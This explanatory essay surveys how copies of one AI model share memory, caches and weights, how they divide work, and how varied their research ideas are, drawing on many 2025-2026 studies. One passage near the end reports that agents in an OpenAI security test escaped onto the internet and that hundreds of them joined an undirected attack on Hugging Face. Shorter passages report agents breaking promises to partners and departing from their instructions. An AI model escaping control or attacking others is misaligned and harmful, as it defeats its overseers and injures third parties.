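Even when copies exchange enough information, they may fail to combine it. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for a problem among 2 to 100 copies of an open model. For example, each copy might have part of a list of numbers, and all of them had to report the largest number in the whole list. Across 30 kinds of task, the best of three models averaged a success rate of 36.9%. On the hardest tasks, such as sorting a list spread across all the copies, groups of 50 or more never succeeded, although parts of their answers were right. The best model did better when copies sent messages to everyone (40%) than when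 they used shared files (32%). Today's leading models are much stronger, but they would still have to combine the information held by different copies.

Copies can save reading time by storing short lessons in place of full records, but a mistaken lesson can remain after the record it came from is gone. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent follows a bad rule, its actions go into the record, and a later agent draws the same rule from that record. Deleting the original rule therefore does not remove the error.

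Wang and colleagues tested several kinds of memory with three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. The table gives the average success rate over the nine combinations of model and task.

| What the agent kept | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full records | 53.5% |
| Lessons drawn from records | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Full records, with fresh advice written for each task and then thrown away | 59.9% |

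Full records did better than lessons in seven of the nine combinations. The last method also learned which kind of advice to write, so its lead does not come only from discarding advice. These agents reused their own experience, but the same loop could form when thousands of copies write to one memory.

A shared memory can also make one mistake look like a consensus. If one copy writes down a false claim and five others read and repeat it, six copies appear to agree, but there is only one source. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, using teams of six agents and invented facts. Another copy of the same model then answered questions using only the shared memory. When the memory held a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, this copy repeated the claim 97 to 99% of the time for all four models,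 including Claude Opus 5. The copy had no other way to check the claim, whereas a research agent can often run an experiment.

Filtering what goes into the memory was of limited help. With Claude Opus 5, a rule that required two independent sources let in 25% of the false claims but only 11% of the true ones. Using the model itself as a judge let in 47% of the false claims and 44% of the true ones. A rule that relied on labels that marked sources as authoritative did best, letting in 12% of the false claims and 35% of the true ones, but it failed when a false claim had such a label.

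Stronger models may resist some kinds of contamination. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) filled a memory with needlessly long answers. An older DeepSeek model that read them began writing longer answers, but a newer DeepSeek model did not, and neither did Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a single run. Believing a false claim is a different problem from copying a style, and a copy may be unable to recognise a false claim from the text alone. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) therefore proposes recording where each entry came from and which version is current.

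### Activations

Sharing activations can spare a copy from reading the same text again. When a language model reads a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value. To work out what comes next, the layer computes a third list, the query, compares it with every key so far, and takes a weighted average of the values:

output = Σ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

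Here q is the query, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, and d is the length of each key. The better a token's key matches the query, the more its value counts. The program saves the keys and values in a KV cache so it does not have to recompute them. Everything the model later uses from the text comes through this cache.

A copy that receives another copy's cache can therefore continue as if it had read the same text. *Agent Primitives* (2026) notes that this requires both to have the same weights and to represent token positions in the same way. A model with different weights would compute queries that do not match the cached keys.

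In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used this to build a team of four copies that passed a problem along a chain. Each copy ran for up to 80 steps without choosing any words, feeding its last layer's output back in as its next input. It then passed its cache to the next copy, which placed that cache before its own. Only the last copy wrote an answer. Compared with single models and teams that used text, the system was up to 14.6% more accurate, produced 71 to 84% fewer output tokens, and ran about four times as fast.

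The average gain in accuracy over text was much smaller, about 2.8%, and may not have come from shared knowledge. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested the same system by secretly swapping the caches, so that a copy working on one problem received the cache from a different problem. They used ordinary test questions, which the receiving copy could answer alone, and questions about made-up facts that only the sending copy had seen. The table gives the results for one model with 8 billion weights.

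| Cache received | Medical exam questions | Questions about the sender's private facts |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 75.2% | 100% |
| One from another problem | 74.8% | 11% |
| All zeros | 60.5% | 2% |

On the medical questions, the copy needed a normal-looking cache, but almost any such cache worked about as well. On the private facts, the right cache contained everything the copy needed, while a wrong one led it to answer from the other problem's facts. Sharing caches could help a lot when copies have run different experiments, but it helps little when they have all read the same question. The copy also scored perfectly when the private facts were in the prompt as text, so this test does not show that a cache can convey more than text.

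Passing a cache between different models is harder. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trained a converter between models and reported accuracy 3.1 to 5.4% higher than when the models exchanged text, at 2.5 times the speed. But when Cheng and colleagues gave the sending model private facts, they detected no transfer of them through the converter. Identical copies also did poorly when they passed on the cache from only about a third of their layers, answering 32% of the questions correctly, compared with 23% when they received the wrong cache.

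The evidence for a gain in speed is stronger. *KVCOMM* (2025) reports that agents which reused each other's caches began their answers up to 7.8 times sooner, though accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by about three percentage points at the highest rate of reuse. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of 18 methods, found that reported delays fell by a factor of 2 to 24, but these were measured in ways too different to compare. Reuse saves the most time on long texts, which take the longest to reread.

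Caches are also large. If a model has 36 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, the cache for a 100,000-token record takes up nearly 15 gigabytes, while the text takes up less than one megabyte. The receiving copy must also fit the cached tokens into its context, so a thousand caches are no easier to fit than a thousand reports. People cannot read a cache, so a company that let its copies communicate this way would lose a record it could use to check their work.

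### Weights

If copies could share what they learn through their weights, every copy would keep the knowledge without using any of its context. Companies already do a version of this when they train a model. Many copies process different data, and after every step the copies average their weight changes, as in Hinton's argument. This requires very fast connections between the computers.

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each copy train alone for many steps before they average. In its simplest form, the update adds one factor, η, to the formula for Hinton's averaging:

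w_new = w + η(Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δw_M) / M

Each Δw is now the total change that one of the M copies has made since the last update, and η sets how much of the average change to apply. If η is 1, the result is the plain average of the copies' weights. DiLoCo works better when each update also includes part of the previous updates.

With the training method DiLoCo, copies that average their weight changes every 500 steps send about 500 times less data than copies that do so at every step. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that models trained this way with up to eight copies predicted text as well as models trained the standard way, though researchers had tested them less on specific tasks. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that DiLoCo also works when the copies train on different kinds of data.

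A newer version lets copies continue without waiting for slow or broken machines. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google researchers simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. A single tightly connected system spent 40% of its time on useful work, compared with 86% for 16 loosely connected copies. In real training runs, the method produced models about as good as those from standard training.

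These copies never move far apart, because they keep returning to shared weights. Averaging is much riskier for copies that have trained separately for a long time. Suppose a tiny model has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by a and then by b. Its task is to multiply by 4.

| First copy (a, b) | Second copy (a, b) | Average (a, b) | Average multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.1, 1.9) | (1.9, 2.1) | (2, 2) | 4 |
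| (4, 1) | (1, 4) | (2.5, 2.5) | 6.25 |

In the first row, both copies multiply by 3.99, and their average is exactly right. In the second row, both copies are perfect, but their average is badly wrong because they solve the problem in different ways, and averaging mixes parts that don't work together.

Model merging runs into this problem with real models. Its basic method, task arithmetic, subtracts the original model's weights from those of each specialist (a copy with further training in one field), averages the differences, and adds some fraction of that average to the original. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) merged a mathematics specialist with a coding specialist. On their own, the specialists solved 84.4% and 81.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, but the merged model solved only 22%. Over six tests, the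 merged model averaged 49.5%, compared with 68% for the original model.

Lee and colleagues tried 22 merges and found that seven did serious damage. They measured how much the specialists interfered with each other by the variance of their changes to each weight. For example, if one specialist raises a weight by 3 and another lowers it by 1, the average change is 1 and the variance is 4. A score based on this variance identified five of the seven harmful merges in advance, with no false alarms. Their repair method, which removes most of the merged change, brought the six-test average back to 67.8%. But the repaired model still lacked much of the specialists' skill. On harder mathematics problems, it scored 30.2%, compared with 53.6% for the mathematics specialist.

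Adding more specialists to a merge soon brings little benefit. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) proves that a merge can usefully combine only a limited number of models, and that each further model adds less. In the experiments of *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), merging about 60% of a pool of nine specialists achieved over 90% of the improvement. Larger models were easier to merge, which is encouraging for companies whose models are far larger than those tested.

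Many developers use distillation instead, which trains one model to imitate several others. In one version, the student model writes an answer, and the specialist for that subject computes how likely it would have been to choose each possible token at every step. Training then reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

The sum runs over all possible tokens v, where p(v) is the student's probability and q(v) is the specialist's. It is zero when the two probabilities match for every token. *Motif 3* (2026) combined seven specialists with a simpler version, in which the specialist gives only the probability of the token the student chose. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) distills five specialists into one model rather than merging them, because merging tended to improve one skill at the expense of another.

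*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared merging and distillation on six specialists that had moved far from their starting model. It measured how much of the specialists' average improvement each method kept.

| Method | Improvement kept |
|---|---|
| Averaging the weights | 24.1% |
| Best merging method | 42.3% |
| Basic distillation | 30.0% |
| Best earlier distillation method | 79.8% |
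| Liang and colleagues' method | 97.0% |

The two most successful methods start with a merged model and then distil the specialists into it. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) introduced the earlier one, after finding that distillation works poorly when the student and its teachers have had very different training. A merged model is a poor final product but makes a better student, because its choices are already closer to those of every specialist. Liang and colleagues also trained the student mainly on questions that a specialist answered correctly and the original model did not. When they used random questions instead, the share kept fell by about 14 percentage points.

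The process took 585 GPU hours, or about 18 hours on 32 chips. In effect, copies that have diverged have to learn from each other the way Hinton's human student learns from a teacher, by practising until their answers match, though they can do it in less than a day.

### The more copies differ, the harder they are to merge

Copies that have learned very different things have the most to gain from pooling, but they are also the hardest to merge. Lee and colleagues showed this by training two copies of a small model, one on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, merging them did no harm. A score that predicts harmful merges grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training, so four times as much training would double it. The researchers then trained both copies on up to a billion more tokens at five times the learning rate. Each copy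 improved in its own domain, but the merged model now averaged 35.8% on the tests, compared with 56.1% for the original model.

*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) found the same pattern in other language models. Extending training from 256 to 2,048 steps raised the specialists' average accuracy from 78.2% to 81.9% but lowered the accuracy of every merged model by at least 2.4 percentage points.

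Further training also makes it harder for copies to share caches, since their weights no longer match. They can still read each other's text reports, which doesn't require matching weights. A company that trains its copies in different directions to make them think differently therefore gives up part of the advantage that identical copies have over people.

Today, a company can transfer everything in one copy's context almost instantly by starting a duplicate from its saved cache, but this does not combine that knowledge with what other copies have learned. Averaging weight changes combines knowledge quickly, but only among copies that train together and average often. Patel's central AI, which continually absorbs what its specialised copies learn, would need something closer to distillation, which still takes hours. Most of these experiments used small or medium-sized open models, and the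 leading companies may have better unpublished methods.

Distillation may also be harder to apply to research than to the skills in these experiments. Liang and colleagues had answers or marking schemes that showed where each specialist did better, so they could choose useful training questions. A copy that has spent a month on a research project may have learned which results to distrust or when to abandon an approach, and no ready-made test exists for that. The company could train the other copies on the project's full record, but they might also learn the mistakes in it.

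If the distillation succeeds and the company replaces all its copies with the new model, the copies will again have the same weights and tendencies. Keeping some of the old specialists running would preserve part of the variety, but the company would have to maintain several models that cannot use each other's caches.

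## Do copies of one model coordinate well in practice?

Copies that can pool what they know still have to decide which of them does what. Suppose a company starts two copies on the same project with the same instructions. They will probably save their results under the same file name and in the same format without discussing it, which is useful because those choices have to match. They will probably also begin with the same experiment, which wastes one copy's effort. The symmetry problem is that copies in the same situation tend to make the same choice, even when they have to divide the work.

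### Ten copies and ten directions

Suppose ten copies each choose one of ten research directions without any contact. If each copy picks direction i with probability pᵢ, all n copies miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)^n. The average number of directions that at least one copy picks is therefore

Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n]

| How the copies choose | Directions covered | Chance that two copies choose the same one |
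|---|---|---|
| All directions equally likely | 6.5 | 10% |
| 91% for one favourite, 1% for each of the others | 1.9 | 83% |
| Someone gives each copy a different direction | 10 | 0% |

A shared favourite is a serious handicap here, because it would take nearly 100 copies with the favourite to cover as many directions as ten copies that choose evenly. But if the ten options were names for a shared file, the favourite would be an advantage. All ten copies would choose the same name 39% of the time, compared with one time in a billion if they chose evenly.

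Contact alone does not solve the problem. Two copies that find they have both chosen direction A may both switch to B, then both switch back, like two people trying to pass in a corridor. If their inputs and computations are exactly the same, they will never separate. Something has to make them different, and there are several ways to do it:

- Each copy can choose between A and B at random. They have an even chance of separating in each round, and a 97% chance of having done so within five.
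- The company can number the copies, so that copy 7 takes the seventh direction on a shared list. Having the same habits helps with this, because every copy will read the rule in the same way.
- A copy can place a lock on a task, which is a record that it has claimed the task and that others must choose something else. Ten copies with the same order of preference will then cover all ten directions. If they all try for their next choice at the same moment, they will make 45 failed claims on the way.
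- A planner, which can be another copy, can assign the work. The others then depend on the planner's list and have to wait for it.

### A thousand agents in agreement

Agents can also become more alike by watching each other. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment by Giordano De Marzo of the University of Konstanz and colleagues, published in *Science Advances*. They simulated groups of agents with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw all the others' choices and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree. Most models tended to pick the more popular option, and small leads could grow until the whole group agreed.

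The same pattern appears in a physics model of magnets, in which many atoms line up in one direction. In the simplest version, the chance of choosing option A is

½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is A's share of the group minus B's, and β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly the popular option attracts an agent. Suppose A leads 60% to 40%, so m is 0.2. If β is 2, the next agent picks A with probability 69%, and the lead tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the probability is 55%, and the lead tends to shrink. The threshold between the two outcomes is a β of 1.

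When agents chose between two equally good options, agreement became very unlikely in groups of more than about 30 for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement in a group of 1,000, the largest in the experiment. A thousand copies that need a common convention could apparently settle on one without a leader. However, because neither option was better, the experiment did not test whether agents would resist a wrong majority. De Marzo warns that individually well-aligned agents can still settle into bad collective states through conformity. A company that wants its copies to make different choices should probably not show them a running count of the others' choices, unless it also tells them to avoid the popular options.

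### Sixteen copies writing a compiler

Locks worked well in an Anthropic project from early 2026. As Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. The copies had no planner and sent each other no messages. A copy locked a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, and if two copies claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose again. The copies usually picked the "next most obvious" problem, so without locks they would probably have duplicated a lot of work. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux for three kinds of processor.

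The 16 copies could easily divide the work while hundreds of separate tests were failing. Then they began compiling the Linux kernel, which is one very large job. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Locks could not help because there was only one task to claim.

Carlini solved this with a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the new compiler had made an error in at least one of the files it compiled. Each copy now had a different set of files to check, so the copies could find and fix different bugs at the same time.

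Sixteen different engineers compiling the same kernel would have hit the same bug, so the kernel episode can't be blamed on the copies being identical, although the engineers might have noticed sooner and discussed how to split the job. The copies' shared habits show more clearly in their preference for the obvious next problem. Code from language models also often repeats functions that already exist, so Carlini assigned one copy to find and merge the duplicates.

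### Two agents adding to one program

Agents have done much worse when they could not see each other's work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same open-source program. The agents worked in separate copies of the code and could message each other, and the researchers then merged the two versions and tested the result. Pairs of agents solved about three tasks in ten, while pairs of human developers solved nine in ten under the same constraints. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models failed as a pair about half the time, so weak programming does not fully explain the failures.

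In an earlier version of *CooperBench* (2026), pairs that used GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent had the same independent chance of causing a failure, the rates for three and four agents would have been about 57% and 47%. The larger drop suggests that agents also interfered with each other's work.

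The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced merge conflicts, in which two agents edit the same lines, but made no significant difference to success. Pairs that opened with a plan had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the others. However, a pair could agree on who would edit which lines and still write features that did not work together, for example because they had not discussed what values the code should use.

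The researchers read the records of 50 failures to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26%, communication broke down, often because an agent did not answer a question. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warned that adding certain lines would cause a conflict, and its partner replied that it would add them all.

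These results are evidence against the idea that copies will understand each other almost perfectly because they share the same concepts. Sharing weights may help a copy predict how its partner would write a function, but not whether the partner has already written it. The most common failure happened after the partner had said that it had written the code. The researchers hypothesize that one reason may be that developers train models to distrust claims they cannot check, whereas an agent in a separate workspace has to rely on its partner's word. They expect training in teamwork to help more than better prompts would.

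The problem also occurs in tasks other than programming features side by side. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) found that models that do well alone can do worse when they have to collaborate.

### When extra agents help

Many early failures came from how the systems were built. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied 1,642 records from seven multi-agent frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. They attributed 44.2% of the failures to system design, 32.3% to misunderstandings and conflicts between agents, and 23.5% to poor checking of results. Redesigning a system while keeping the same model improved its success by up to 15.6%. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that two of these kinds of failure, lost conversation history and needlessly repeated steps, do not arise in the same way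 when each agent keeps its own context.

Whether a team helps also depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and structure. The experiments used nine models and aimed to give every system the same tools, prompts and computing budget. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. The other three kinds used a coordinator, a debate between equals, or both.

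| Task | One agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Crafting items in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | 34.6% |

The table slightly overstates how well teams do, because it uses the best of four kinds of team, chosen after the results were known. Across all the tasks, the average team did about as well as one agent.

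Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read the news about a company while another studies its official filings and a third looks at its operations. Crafting an item, by contrast, is a sequence of short steps, and a single agent could look up the recipe, move the materials and finish in three turns. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, then used up its budget on messages about them.

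The number of those messages grows quickly with the size of the team. A formula fitted to the results gives the number of turns as 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724 for n agents, which is about 24 turns for three agents and 157 for ten. On a fixed budget, each agent in a large team has little left for its own thinking. A company with plenty of computing power could raise the budget, but it would still have to wait for the extra turns.

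The same paper proposes as a rule of thumb that a team tends to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and to hurt above that. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would gain or lose in 15 of 16 cases, but each case had only 20 tasks. Part of the pattern also comes from how the gain is calculated. It is the team's score minus the single agent's, so a single agent that scores well by luck makes the team look worse.

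Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service, using about 7,950 simulated conversations. Each team consisted of three agents running the same model: one talked to the customer, one used the database and one advised on company policy. In the main analysis, teams scored 28 percentage points lower than single agents on average. They scored 13 and 22 points lower in the two cases where the rule predicted they would do better. When Yang and Shi removed the limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent's score, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens.

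However, the lead agent planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and the other agent deviated from about three-quarters of its instructions to change records. A better design might have improved the results.

### Teams that organise their own research

Some groups of copies have done more than a single agent could. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a system of nine agents that all use Claude Sonnet 4.6 and have no central planner. Three analysts propose experiments and six agents run them. The agents discuss the problem on a shared forum, criticise proposals before using computing time on them, and form teams around different directions. They keep a list of failed directions to avoid repeating them. When a team stops making progress, the agents reopen the discussion and may regroup.

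Simple conventions break the symmetry between copies. Each agent has its own name and role. Once most agents have voted to end a discussion, the participating analyst whose name comes last in the alphabet writes down the new teams. Agents claim experiments from a queue, which rejects any claim based on an outdated version, so two agents never run the same experiment by accident.

Gao and colleagues used the system to improve the training of a small language model. The team of agents took 34 experiments to reach a result that a single agent reached after 65. Both then started from a version the team had already improved. The team made seven further improvements in 93 experiments, although one only recalibrated the starting score, while the single agent made none in 100. The team's first improvement changed the order of two steps inside the model. The single agent never proposed this change,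 and mostly kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values. Since both used the same model, the extra ideas came from how the agents worked together, not from different weights. But the comparison equalised only the number of experiments, and the team used more tokens.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table gives the results on four tasks. Higher scores are better except in the last column.

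| Version | Predicting a drug's heart risk | Communication between cells | Drug binding to blood proteins | Language model training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.867 | 0.924 | 0.873 | 0.9777 |
| Fixed teams | 0.807 | 0.628 | 0.811 | 0.9833 |
| No feedback between agents | 0.819 | 0.908 | 0.714 | 0.9814 |
| Agents share nothing | 0.853 | 0.435 | 0.784 | 0.9833 |

The full system did best on every task, but partial cooperation was sometimes worse than none. On the heart risk task, agents that shared nothing did better than agents in fixed teams, perhaps because they could abandon an unpromising direction.

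Sharing one best version is also risky because a lucky result can mislead every agent that builds on it. The system therefore accepts an improvement immediately only if it is more than twice the usual variation between runs, and repeats the experiment for smaller ones. By a rough calculation, if the score to beat is accurate and the variation is normally distributed, this check lets through about 26% of changes that have no effect, compared with 50% without it.

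Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, used much less structure. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a research area, papers and computing tools, and told them to keep making correct and useful progress. A fresh agent reviewed each result. Within weeks, and with little management, the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months. Without a comparison with a single agent, it is hard to say how much working as a group contributed.

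They also describe much larger groups. In September 2026, about ten thousand OpenAI agents proved in 88 hours that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. A computer check of the proof took another 17 hours. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million each. Two months earlier, agents in an OpenAI security test had escaped onto the internet and turned a service there into a message board. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents on it, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. No human directed them to do this. Both cases show that very large groups can sustain joint work for days, but neither shows how much of that work was duplicated.

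### Which failures come from sameness

One way to tell whether a failure comes from sameness is to imagine replacing one of the copies with a different model of equal ability. If two copies pick the same first experiment, replacing one would often lead to different picks, so sameness caused the failure. An agent that breaks its promises would be just as bad a partner for a different model, so that failure comes from its weak teamwork. Mixing models also wouldn't help a team whose planner cannot see the tools, or one that splits a three-step job between three agents.

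*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* includes a small version of this test, with 13 mixed teams that searched the web for information. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, while mixed teams that debated as equals scored 2 points higher. This suggests that using copies of one model was not the main problem on that task, but the mixed teams often included weaker models, so the loss of ability may have hidden any benefit from variety.

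*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a mathematical analysis, treats shared failures and limited communication as separate bottlenecks, so fixing one may leave the other in place. Once a hierarchy of agents is close to its limit, adding more agents helps little unless they communicate better or their failures become less alike.

Newer models have improved most in individual skill. Carlini gave the compiler project to several generations of Claude. The earliest Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that compiled Linux. Copies of Opus 4.6 also often had merge conflicts but could resolve them without help. Teamwork has probably improved too, because the largest groups of 2026 did things that would be hard to explain if they coordinated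 as badly as the 2025 models in *CooperBench*. However, nobody ran both on the same tasks.

Sameness seems less likely to fade as models become more capable. In De Marzo's experiment, the more capable models generally reached agreement in larger groups, so conformity seemed to grow with ability. Greater capability also doesn't help one copy differ from another if both receive the same information and reason the same way. However, a more capable copy may realise that it is one of many and ask for a number or roll a die.

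Numbering copies, using locks and randomizing their choices takes little effort, but if ten copies can think of only three directions between them, at least eight will share a direction with another copy, however well they coordinate.

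## Do copies propose the same ideas?

The range of ideas that copies propose depends on how their model distributes probability among possible ideas. Both main stages of training tend to concentrate that probability on familiar ideas.

### Why samples cluster

A language model first learns to predict text that people have written. If most papers on a problem use one approach, a good predictor will usually propose that approach when given a description of the problem. It learns how often people write about an idea, which may have little to do with how well the idea would work.

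Published research is also a biased sample of what researchers know. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that journals favour positive results and ideas that fit current theory, so a model that learns from them starts with each field's consensus. They worry, for example, that models asked for new solid electrolytes for lithium batteries will keep suggesting LLZO and NASICON, two families of materials that already dominate the literature.

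Developers then train the model on people's preferences. Raters compare answers, and the training makes the preferred kinds more likely without letting the model move too far from its starting point. In the standard version, the ideal result is

q(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after this training, and r(y) is the raters' score for that answer. β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to its starting point, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose β is 1 and raters slightly prefer familiar ideas.

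| Idea | Probability before | Score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50% | 2 | 78% |
| Less familiar | 30% | 1 | 17% |
| Unusual | 20% | 0 | 4% |

After this training, the chance that two copies propose the same idea rises from 38% to 65%, and the chance that at least one of ten copies proposes the unusual idea falls from 89% to 35%.

Experts seem to prefer familiar ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses that language models had proposed from the background to the scientists' own recent papers. They were more willing to adopt a hypothesis the more it resembled their own. They considered such hypotheses less novel but more likely to be true, and likely truth affected their choices more than twice as much as novelty did. A model trained on ratings like these would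 learn to favour familiar ideas.

Adding agents that criticise and rank proposals may not solve the problem. Bisht and colleagues note that these agents choose among ideas the model has already produced, so they cannot select one that it never produced.

### How researchers measure the diversity of ideas

Most studies use an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. If *x* and *y* are two such vectors, each scaled to a length of 1, the cosine distance between them is

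1 − x·y

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The average distance over every pair of ideas in a set measures how spread out the ideas are.

This average can hide a lot of repetition. Suppose a set of 100 ideas consists of 50 copies of one idea and 50 copies of another, and the distance between the two ideas is 1. The average distance between pairs is about 0.5, the same as for 100 different ideas that are each at a distance of 0.5 from all the others.

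The Vendi score can tell these cases apart. It starts from a table of the similarities between all *n* ideas, divides each entry by *n*, and computes the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These add up to 1 and show how the ideas divide among separate directions. The score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

It gives an effective number of distinct ideas, which is 2 for the two repeated ideas and about 19 for the hundred different ones. If ideas in the same category are identical and ideas in different categories have nothing in common, the sum in the formula becomes the ordinary entropy of the categories' shares. For example, if seven of ten copies propose the same idea and the other three each propose something different, the group has about 2.6 effective ideas.

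A simpler method is to count duplicates. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas, and about 95% of them were duplicates. The result depends on how similar two ideas must be to count as duplicates, and the model is now more than two years old.

All of these methods compare texts, so they can misjudge how similar the underlying ideas are. "This drug affects sleep" and "this drug has no effect on sleep" have very similar wording, but they contradict each other. Two proposals to use the same trick, one in chemistry and one in economics, may look unrelated because they share few technical terms.

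### Ideas from five models

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) is the largest comparison with human research. It covers 219,655 AI-generated ideas from 155 research areas in 12 fields, including medicine, physics and sociology. In each run, a model received the titles and abstracts of five related papers published between 2020 and 2025 and proposed a research idea.

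The researchers used five models and five methods of generating ideas. In the simplest method, the model answered a single prompt. In the other four, it revised its own idea several times, planned the research in stages, held a dialogue between a simulated postdoc and PhD student, or ran a tournament between competing hypotheses. In these four methods, the model could also search for more papers. All the prompts asked for novelty, and one asked for an idea "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

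To reduce the effect of writing style, Tang and Yang had a language model summarise every AI idea and human paper in the same format. They then compared embeddings of the research questions and methods. The table gives their four main results.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth: average distance between ideas in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
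| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The difference in breadth is consistent but not very large. If every pair of ideas were equally far apart, the angle between two AI ideas would be about 64 degrees, compared with 66 degrees for two human papers. AI ideas were less spread out than human papers with all five models, with all five systems, and in every field except mathematics, where they were slightly more spread out. Even in mathematics, they stayed closer to the starting papers than later human work did.

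Mixing models made the ideas only slightly more diverse. Ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average, which closes about a third of the gap with human papers. Ideas from different systems were 0.572 apart.

The choice of system had more effect on how far ideas moved from the starting papers. The average distance was 0.265 with a single prompt and 0.382 with the dialogue, compared with 0.410 for human papers.

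The AI ideas also mostly kept the research questions of the papers they started from. Only 10.5% had a new research question, while 90.4% had a new method. In one example, Tang and Yang gave all five systems the same papers about AI models that learn from networks. One paper used random walks (paths from point to point through a network), and another used polynomial functions. All five proposals used random walks or polynomials, and three combined them.

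The comparison with human papers is somewhat unfair to the models. The models were prompted to build on five papers, and an idea that combines several papers tends to lie between them. The follow-on human papers only had to cite one of the five, perhaps in passing. A person told to combine the same five papers might also have stayed close to them.

Four of the five models were also small open models, with between 8 and 35 billion weights. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, accounted for only 2,400 of about 233,000 runs, and those runs all used starting papers from 2022. But its results don't suggest that more capable models have more varied ideas. Its breadth was 0.518, the lowest of the five, compared with 0.585 for human papers in the same sample, and its distance from the starting papers was only 0.289.

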